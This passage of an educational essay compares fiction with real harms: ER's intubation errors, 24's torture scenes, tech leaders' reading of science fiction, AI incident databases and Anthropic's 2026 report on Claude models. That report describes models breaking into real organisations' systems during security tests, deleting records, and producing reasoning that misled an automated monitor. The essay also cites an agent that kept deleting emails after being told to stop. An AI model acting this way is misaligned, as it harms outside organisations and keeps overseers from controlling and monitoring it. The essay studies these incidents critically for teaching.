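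When asked in the questionnaire whether any of these works had influenced their thinking about computing ethics, most students answered in general terms, such as "It influenced me to reflect on life". Some mentioned addiction to social media or dependence on AI. Others feared that people might lose control of systems such as drones and driverless cars, and many of these fears came from the idea that AI could become independent and harm people.

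De Meireles and Silva's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that science fiction shapes how young people think about ethical dilemmas. Before handing out the questionnaire, they explained the study's purpose and discussed how art had anticipated ethical debates in computing, using Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example. One question then asked about machines that cause a moral problem by following a rule to the letter, which is the subject of many of Asimov's stories. Students who worried about runaway AI may have got the idea from a film, the news or the discussion before the questionnaire.

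The survey is more useful as preparation for teaching. If students mention only machines that escape control, the teacher knows to spend time on a hiring program that does exactly what its owner wanted and still treats applicants unfairly.

### A breathing tube on television

Doctors may help a patient who can't breathe by passing a tube into the windpipe, which is called intubation. They first have to position the patient's head and neck correctly, and fewer than half of the trainee doctors in one Canadian study managed this. The Los Angeles Times' *'ER' and intubation* (2009) describes a follow-up survey exploring why, in which many trainees said they had received little supervision or had in effect taught themselves. Their most common source of training was trial and error, followed by television medical dramas, above all *ER*.

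Peter Brindley, a critical care doctor at the University of Alberta, and a colleague therefore checked the programme. They watched two full seasons, which had 42 episodes and showed 41 attempts at intubation. In 22 of these attempts, the patient had no sign of a neck or spinal injury and the camera showed enough to judge the patient's position. Correct positioning has three parts: bending the lower neck forward, tilting the head back, and raising the ears in front of the breastbone. A few attempts got one part right, but none got all three.

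Brindley and Needham (2009) suggest in the subtitle of *Positioning prior to endotracheal intubation on a television medical drama* that "perhaps life mimics art", and their caution is justified. The trainees named *ER* as a source, which is better evidence than a resemblance alone. But the ranking doesn't show how many of them relied on it, and the report doesn't compare trainees who learned from television with those who didn't. There are also many ways to position a head badly, so the evidence would be more convincing if *ER*'s viewers had shared one unusual mistake with the actors and other trainees had not.

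Alternatively, the actors on *ER* and the trainees may both have learned the fault from doctors. The show employed medical advisers, and Brindley suspected that doctors who train emergency physicians often don't appreciate correct positioning themselves.

A later experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Teachers commonly tell students to put the patient in the "sniffing position", as if smelling the air. In *Teaching airway resuscitation to novices*, Brindley and Needham randomly assigned novices to receive this instruction, a plain anatomical one, the phrase "win with the chin", or no instruction, and then had them position a manikin. The participants were medical students and first-year trainees in surgery and internal medicine, according to the journal report, *Teaching airway management to novices* (2010). The sniffing instruction did no better than no instruction (p = 0.53),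 while "win with the chin" (p = 0.002) and the anatomical instruction (p = 0.023) both did better.

A trainee who had never seen *ER* could therefore have received the standard advice and still done the procedure badly. *ER* may have made things worse, but poor teaching alone could explain much of the problem.

### *24* and the cadets

The television series *24* began just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its hero, the American agent Jack Bauer, regularly tortures people to stop terrorist plots. David Danzig of the campaign group Human Rights First counted 89 torture scenes in the first six seasons. Danzig writes in *Reforming Interrogation Practices* that in virtually all of them, a terrorist who is willing to die gives up the secret within seconds.

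Patrick Finnegan, a brigadier general and dean of the US Military Academy at West Point, had taught cadets the laws of war for years. He said it had become harder to convince some cadets that America had to respect human rights when terrorists did not, and he partly blamed the television series *24*. Cadets asked, "If torture is wrong, what about '24'?" CBS News' *Torture in The Living Room* quotes his account from a *New Yorker* profile of the series' creator. Gary Solis, who also used to teach at West Point, said his students often brought up the show's hero, Jack Bauer, when discussing what interrogators may do, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Does '24' encourage US interrogators to 'torture' detainees?* Solis thought Bauer would be prosecuted in real life. Danzig found that some instructors watched *24* every Monday night so that they could argue with their students about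 it.

These teachers knew their students well, and several noticed the same thing, but they didn't survey cadets before and after they watched or compare viewers with non-viewers. The attacks could have made cadets more willing to accept torture and also made the programme popular. Danzig's figures fit this explanation, since torture scenes on prime-time American television rose from about four a year before 2001 to more than 120 a year afterwards. Cadets who already approved of Bauer's methods may also have been the keenest viewers. The survey about films and killer robots has the same problem.

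The evidence that soldiers copied particular techniques is somewhat better. Tony Lagouranis, a former army interrogator in Iraq, said that colleagues once asked a translator to pretend he was being tortured to frighten a prisoner. They had just watched a similar scene on a DVD (Taipei Times, 2007). Danzig also cites an inspector general's notes of an interview with a platoon leader, who said that soldiers were using interrogation techniques they remembered from films and television. In the translator's case, the DVD probably supplied the idea, because the imitation was specific and came straight after the scene, but the men might have mistreated the prisoner without it.

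The best reason to doubt that television was the main cause is that the government had changed the rules. Opinio Juris' *Prime Time Torture* (2007) calls part of the campaign's reasoning circular. It quotes an argument that Hollywood's writers "did not create the environment" that led to abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. According to that argument, the government created it by authorising harsh interrogation, suspending the Geneva Conventions and giving soldiers tasks they had not been trained for.

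The two explanations are compatible. Untrained soldiers under orders to get results needed interrogation techniques, and trainee doctors without a supervisor needed to learn about airways. Fiction seems to have filled these gaps in their training. If so, the best remedy was proper instruction and supervision, regardless of what they watched.

The cadets, by contrast, did have a course on the laws of war, but fiction competed with what their teachers told them, partly by presenting torture as effective. In Human Rights First's focus groups, people who were unsure about torture kept asking how it could be wrong if it worked. *24* showed it working almost every time. According to Danzig, the show's producers had never spoken to an interrogator until the campaigners brought some to meet them in late 2006. The laboratory experiments showed that people can pick up false facts from stories, and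 in this case the false fact supported the moral conclusion that torture was acceptable.

One of the programme's producers answered that people can tell television from reality. Danzig's experience suggests this is too simple. He campaigned against torture by day, but when he watched the DVDs at night he found himself urging Bauer on, even though he knew the series was fiction. He kept campaigning, though, so the story changed what he felt for an evening without changing what he did.

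### Do technology leaders misread science fiction?

The historian Jill Lepore argues in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026, that technology companies and their allies are replacing government by consent with rule by privately owned machines. She says their leaders are guided by science fiction they have misunderstood. Kavenna's review of the book, *The Ghost in the Machine*, quotes her complaint that these leaders treat dystopian novels as "a set of assembly instructions". The novelist Charles Stross made a similar argument earlier in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They…*, published in Scientific American.

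In the Scientific American interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, Lepore describes what she thinks Silicon Valley's leaders miss in stories such as the one about a robot that is told to make paper clips and kills everyone because people get in the way. Following the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, she argues that the modern corporation already pursues a single goal without pity or accountability. On this reading, executives who fear the robot should look at the company they run. She also says that these leaders prefer Asimov and Robert Heinlein and never read Chiang, Octavia Butler or Ursula Le Guin.

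Chiang's reading would be a good class exercise because students would have to ask who gave the machine its goal and who profits from it. But it doesn't settle how real AI systems behave. Lepore says there is no particular reason to expect actual robots to act like the one in the story unless the people who run such corporations program them to. Only evidence about actual systems can show whether she is right.

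The strongest reply comes from Boucher and McAvan, two literary scholars who dislike the technology leaders' politics as much as Lepore does. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, they point out that these men praise Iain M. Banks, a socialist, more often than any other author. Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos have both named Banks as a favourite, Mark Zuckerberg picked one of Banks's Culture novels for his reading list, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the series "formative". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discusses it in an essay on the benefits of AI.

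Boucher and McAvan think the novels themselves are ambivalent, whereas critics usually say that such readers must have missed the point. The Culture is free, equal and rich, but superintelligent machines run it, and its secret service does terrible things for good ends. Someone who wants wise machines to make politics unnecessary can find support for that in the text. The Culture is also mostly attractive, so a reader who hopes to build something like it has not misread a warning as instructions.

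Boucher and McAvan also doubt that novels determine what these leaders do. They think science fiction has influenced the industry's politics but mainly gives leaders a ready-made way to describe and justify their plans. This seems more plausible than Lepore's version, because chief executives who name a favourite novel in public are also choosing how to present themselves. We can't tell from public statements what the same person would have built without the book.

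Their reply weakens the charge of misreading but does not address a different mistake. A reader can understand Banks perfectly and still be wrong to expect real machines to be kind, since the machines in the Culture are kind because Banks decided they would be. Yudkowsky's complaint about fictional evidence applies here too, although this story is hopeful instead of frightening. Better literary criticism would not necessarily correct the mistake. A teacher would have to ask what reason there is, outside the novel, to think a powerful machine will be benevolent.

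### Can discussion correct what people have picked up?

Teachers have tried to undo the influence of a story. Human Rights First made two short films that contrast Bauer's methods with real interrogation, and Danzig says that 1,200 military educators used them, at West Point and elsewhere. Danzig does not report any measurement of whether cadets changed their minds or how soldiers who had seen the films later treated prisoners.

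Finnegan wanted the programme's makers to correct it themselves with an episode "where torture backfires". Like *Night Shift*, such an episode might work better than a lecture because viewers would see a character they admire face the consequences, but nobody compared the two.

There seems to be no trial of whether guided discussion removes a false belief or bad habit that professionals have taken from fiction. The nearest experiments give mixed results. The only one of Marsh and Fazio's remedies that helped was having people mark errors as they read, whereas a teacher usually meets students years after they saw the film. Brindley and Needham's manikin experiment, which tested corrections to a skill, showed that wording matters a great deal, since the advice teachers had relied on worked no better than saying nothing. A discussion of *The Terminator* could fail in the same way if the teacher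 only tells students that the film is unrealistic and doesn't give them a better account of what goes wrong with AI systems. It could even do harm by reminding students of the plot.

The intubation case would suit a trial because correct positioning is defined and easy to measure. Researchers could show all the trainees a few scenes from *ER* with incorrect positioning. One group would then discuss the actors' mistakes with an instructor, another would get the same correct instruction for the same length of time without any mention of *ER*, and a third would get no teaching until after the test. Everyone would position a manikin that day and again a month later. With about 100 trainees in each group, the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct positioning from 45 to 65 percent. If the two taught groups did equally well, instructors could leave *ER* out and spend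 the time on practice.

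## How the plots of AI fiction compare with actual AI harms

Records of what AI systems have done so far show which harms popular plots, such as that of *The Terminator*, leave out and which they got right. Nobody has a complete manual of AI harms, so this check is more limited than an instructor's check of *ER* against a manual on airways.

### The plots that dominate

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted the recurring plots and character types into four hopes about AI, each paired with a fear.

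| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people no longer need each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people |

Each hope about AI turns into a matching fear when people lose control of the technology. For example, a robot army makes the people who command it feel safe until it stops obeying them. Cave and Dihal argue that these hopes and fears can influence how people develop, use and regulate AI, even when they have little to do with the real technology.

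The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts and covers the English-speaking West. The same Cambridge research centre was involved in both projects, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. According to the Royal Society, popular stories tend to give AI a human body and to be either wildly optimistic or catastrophic. Control, or its loss, was also a recurring theme in an analysis of film subtitles presented at one workshop.

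Film-makers have practical reasons for these choices. A film needs bodies on screen and a conflict to drive the plot, and a perfect world is dull to watch. Studios also prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. The Royal Society lists current problems that are harder to turn into a compelling story, including biased or inaccurate automated decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure.

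### What the incident records contain

The AI Incident Database, which the class at Carnegie Mellon used, contained 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Daniel Atherton, who writes the database's regular roundups, sorts new entries by type. The table combines the figures from the *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (Atherton, 2026) and the one for May to July, and merges a few of the smaller categories. Many of the examples are allegations or press reports.

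| Type of incident | Entries added | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 49 | A cloned voice in a fake kidnapping call |
| Political deception and influence | 41 | Fake videos of a quarrel between Kosovo's leaders |
| Errors in legal, official and news documents | 29 | Invented references in South Africa's draft AI policy |
| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 25 | Robotaxis in closed construction zones |
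| Privacy, identity and reputation | 24 | Robot vacuum cleaners that exposed camera footage |
| Sexual images and harassment | 23 | Fake nude images used for extortion |
| AI agents and cyberattacks | 23 | A coding agent that deleted a company's database |
| Chatbots and personal harm | 20 | A chatbot that reinforced a user's delusions |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 15 | A false face match that put a woman in jail for months |
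| Pricing, hiring and profiling | 8 | Hiring software that secretly scored applicants |

Scams, political deception and sexual images account for 113 of the 257 entries, or 44 percent. In most of these cases, a person used AI to deceive or abuse someone else, and the software did roughly what its user wanted. These cases fit the uprising plot poorly and the hope of dominance better, although films about dominance usually feature a would-be conqueror rather than a scammer who sells, for example, a fake cure for joint pain.

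The table does not show how common each harm is. Fourteen of the 25 political entries from May to July concern Kosovo, because Atherton had searched the Kosovo press for incidents that foreign media had missed. An entry can also cover one victim or thousands. One from the previous batch covers 5,000 Swedes who lost 500 million kronor to fake investment advertisements. Stanford HAI adds that the database favours English-language media and highly visible events.

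The OECD runs a second database, which automatically collects news reports in several languages. Its monthly count reached 435 in January 2026. But the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, so some of the increase may reflect journalists writing more about AI.

### Harms that popular plots rarely show

Fraud is the clearest omission. The news site Cybernews examined 346 incidents from 2025 and found that 132 involved fraud, according to TechRound. Of these, 107 used fake audio, video or images. In his summary for November 2025 to January 2026, Atherton wrote that people should think of the dominant threat as "industrialized plausibility" rather than "superintelligence". He meant cheaply made fakes that spread widely before anyone checks them. This is a fair description of the entries in the database but a weaker forecast, since the database covers only past harms.

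Faulty advice is similarly undramatic. A Canadian tax agency's chatbot reportedly gave many people incorrect filing guidance, and several popular chatbots gave British users wrong information about savings accounts. These chatbots have no hostile plan and may not be very capable, but they do damage because many people trust them.

Biased scoring is rare in popular plots and may also be underrepresented in the database. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants from one group and 15 percent from another. A third of the second group's wrongful rejections would not have happened at the first group's error rate, but no individual applicant can tell whether theirs is one of them. Someone has to compare error rates across many applicants to find the bias. Since the database relies on journalism, it probably misses some of the same harms that fiction does.

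### Events that fiction foreshadowed

Some old plots resemble actual AI harms. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's story "The Sandman" (1816), a young man falls in love with a woman, discovers that she is an automaton and loses his mind. Atherton's summary for February to April includes a person who customised ChatGPT as an "AI boyfriend", talked to it for more than 20 hours a week, and described intense grief when it lost its memory of their conversations. The fear of alienation in Cave and Dihal's scheme was therefore a useful warning, although nobody could have learned from Hoffmann's story to look for a limit on a chatbot's memory.

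Forster's "The Machine Stops" foreshadowed the danger of relying on one system, as when robotaxis in Wuhan reportedly stopped in traffic during a system failure and stranded some of their passengers. Stories of disobedient machines have a counterpart in an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta director responsible for AI alignment after she told it to stop. Killer robots have a partial counterpart in an AI-enabled targeting system that reportedly played a role in a deadly American strike on an Iranian school.

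These stories and the actual incidents have similar outcomes, but their causes may be completely different. An engineer needs to know what caused an incident to prevent it from happening again.

### The Claude incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described a fourth incident, from January. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve hidden information from another machine. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

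In outline, this matches the familiar plot of an AI escaping the laboratory and attacking the outside world, though the details fit less well. Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, links such incidents to science fiction in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and describes the models as "escaping their secure testing environments".

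| Familiar plot | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| The machine breaks out of confinement | A configuration error had left the way open |
| It wants freedom or power | It kept working on the assigned exercise |
| It hides what it is doing | It did not try to conceal its actions |
| Machines conspire | Each run involved one model working alone |
| It harms outsiders | It entered real systems and, in one incident, deleted records |

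The misconfiguration was the immediate cause, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But the misconfiguration does not explain why the models carried on when there were signs that the systems were real. It also does not explain a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and that the model still took unauthorised actions.

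In its July report, Anthropic put more weight on the operational mistake. It wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as their written reasoning often stated. By September the company had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on a model's stated beliefs. Empathy scales have a similar problem because they also rely on self-reports.

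The clearest evidence of bias concerns Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Investigators took individual pieces of the evidence it had seen and showed them to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the test. They also reran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

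The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Its stopping may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic did not find a single root cause. One may be that the models had trained in so many simulations that they tended to assume they were in one when unsure. A more ordinary decision probably also contributed. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with exercises meant to teach it to accept failure when it could not legitimately complete a task. Employees found a version without these exercises more usable, and the company released that one, which it now considers a mistake. Accident narratives often include people choosing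 convenience over a safeguard of uncertain value, but that choice would add little drama to a film about a rebellious machine.

Some of the findings are closer to the plots of AI fiction. Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm more readily when it was told that no outside observer would see them. Its reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. When investigators removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. This resembles the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot persuades a man to help it escape, although Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to evade oversight.

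The account comes from Anthropic, which built the models. The company has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access to its transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

An engineer who had seen only films about escaping machines might sensibly have recommended stronger confinement. That engineer would have been less likely to think of testing a model on an exercise it cannot legitimately complete, or of showing a monitor the model's actions without the model's explanation. Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985) has no rebellious AI, but it comes closer to the cause because a boy destroys a real enemy while believing he is in a simulation. A teacher who chose only stories with an AI in them would miss this novel.

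### The dispute over frightening stories

The essayist Amanda Gefter argues that stories in which AI wants to survive, seizes resources or manipulates people reveal more about people than about language models. Her main example in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is an anecdote the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle designed to keep robots off a website. In Harari's version, it hired a worker on an odd-jobs site to solve the puzzle and lied about being a robot. Gefter calls the anecdote "wildly misleading" after comparing it with transcripts of the experiment.

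Her example shows that accounts of a true event can become less accurate as people retell them to fit a familiar plot. Retelling could easily distort the Claude incidents in the same way, since "AI escapes and attacks companies" is shorter and more exciting than an account of a misconfigured test and biased reasoning. But models may still be able to deceive people even if an anecdote about one of them is inaccurate.

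Others think people are too quick to dismiss a risk when it resembles a film. In 2014, while *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine, was in cinemas, the scientists Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in *The Independent* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake. Another industry offers some support for this view. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that fear of nuclear disaster had helped make safety part of the culture of nuclear power, though this is the recollection of people who took part in the debate. The Royal Society also warns that false fears can lead to bad regulation or draw attention away from current problems.

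By Yudkowsky's argument against treating fiction as evidence, a film about a machine rebellion should neither raise nor lower a viewer's estimate of the risk. Someone who put it at 2 percent before watching should still put it at 2 percent afterwards. If a person's fear comes entirely from a film, that is a good reason to give their opinion less weight, but not to lower an estimate based on something else.

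In 2018 the Royal Society objected that many AI stories concerned technology decades or even centuries away. That objection is also weaker now, because in the 2026 tests models worked on their own for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch and broke into real systems. A story about a capable machine acting independently is no longer remote from the technology, even if it gets the machine's motives wrong.

Finn further complicates Gefter's view by arguing that stories about AI help shape what AI becomes, because language models learn from human writing, including those stories. If he is right, a frightening story could both reveal something about people and affect the machine. But Finn does not measure the size of this effect, and the possible causes Anthropic investigated were training exercises, not novels.

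### Scoring stories against history

The writer James Yu tried a more systematic comparison in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (November 2026). Yu scored well-known stories on how closely they matched the way people built AI, what it could do, and how it reached the public. Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) scored highest (65), followed by a short story by Ken Liu (62), Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora* (61), Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (61) and William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* (60).

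Chiang's novella follows two people who spend years teaching digital creatures that a company sells as companions. The company fails, its virtual world becomes outdated, and the owners struggle to pay for a move to a new one. The incident records include a similar loss, that of the user who grieved for a chatbot's lost memory. Yu also praises a scene in Heinlein's novel in which a computer learns which jokes are funny from two people's ratings, and may be telling the newer rater what she wants to hear. Its counterpart in the records is the chatbots that reinforced delusions.

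Yu alone assigned the scores, with hindsight, out of curiosity about which stories got it right. None of the 15 criteria concerns harm directly, so a story could score well and teach nothing about safety. Choosing the most accurate stories would also leave gaps. The top five all scored zero for research discovery, although AI has since made major discoveries in mathematics.

Writers who want to fill those gaps also risk being misunderstood. Chiang told the novelist Charlie Jane Anders (2026), in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, that no author can guarantee that readers will understand a story correctly. Anders worries that technology companies turn stories about conscious machines into publicity, which is similar to Lepore's complaint that their leaders misread dystopias. Chiang suggests setting such stories in a distant future or another world, or explaining the science carefully enough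 that nobody confuses the invented machine with a chatbot. He also suggests a story about an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible.

That last story would address faulty advice, which popular plots neglect. But a reading list containing only stories about incompetent machines would also mislead students, since the models in the 2026 tests were dangerous partly because they were good at their task.

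### What a reading list would need

Anyone compiling a reading list to widen technologists' attention should start from the ways harm happens, then look for a text about each. Some of the best texts will be true accounts, and some of the best fiction may not involve AI.

| Gap in the popular plots | Possible material | Question for the class |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI to deceive others | The record of a voice-cloning scam | Which step could the software's maker have made harder? |
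| Harm that appears only in statistics | A hiring case, with error rates for each group | How could a rejected applicant find out? |
| Confident bad advice | The Canadian tax chatbot, or a student's version of Chiang's climate story | Who would notice the mistake, and when? |
| Danger without a wish to rebel | Anthropic's assessment, paired with *Ender's Game* | What should the model and its testers each have checked? |
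| Dependence on a product | *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | What does the company owe its users when it closes? |
| Harm that foreign media overlook | Atherton's entries from Kosovo | Who would report this if it happened here? |

The list should keep at least one story about an uprising. Students will know the plot anyway, and the class can discuss which steps in it require the machine to want power and which could result from a poorly specified task. They could then do the same with the Claude incidents.

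The stories should also come from a range of authors. The Royal Society found that women and people of colour have less chance to write well-known stories or appear in them as protagonists. It mentions *Robots of Brixton* (2011), an independent film, as a critique of the usual portrayal of robots as white. A wider range of authors will probably bring in hazards that others overlook, but each text needs checking because a lesser-known author can still use a common plot.

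Six or seven vivid texts could lead students to focus too much on a new set of harms. To limit this, the teacher could share what is known about how often each harm occurs and how many people it affects, and say so when nobody knows. Students could finish by describing a harm that none of the readings contains, using the 17 types from the health care experiment as a checklist.
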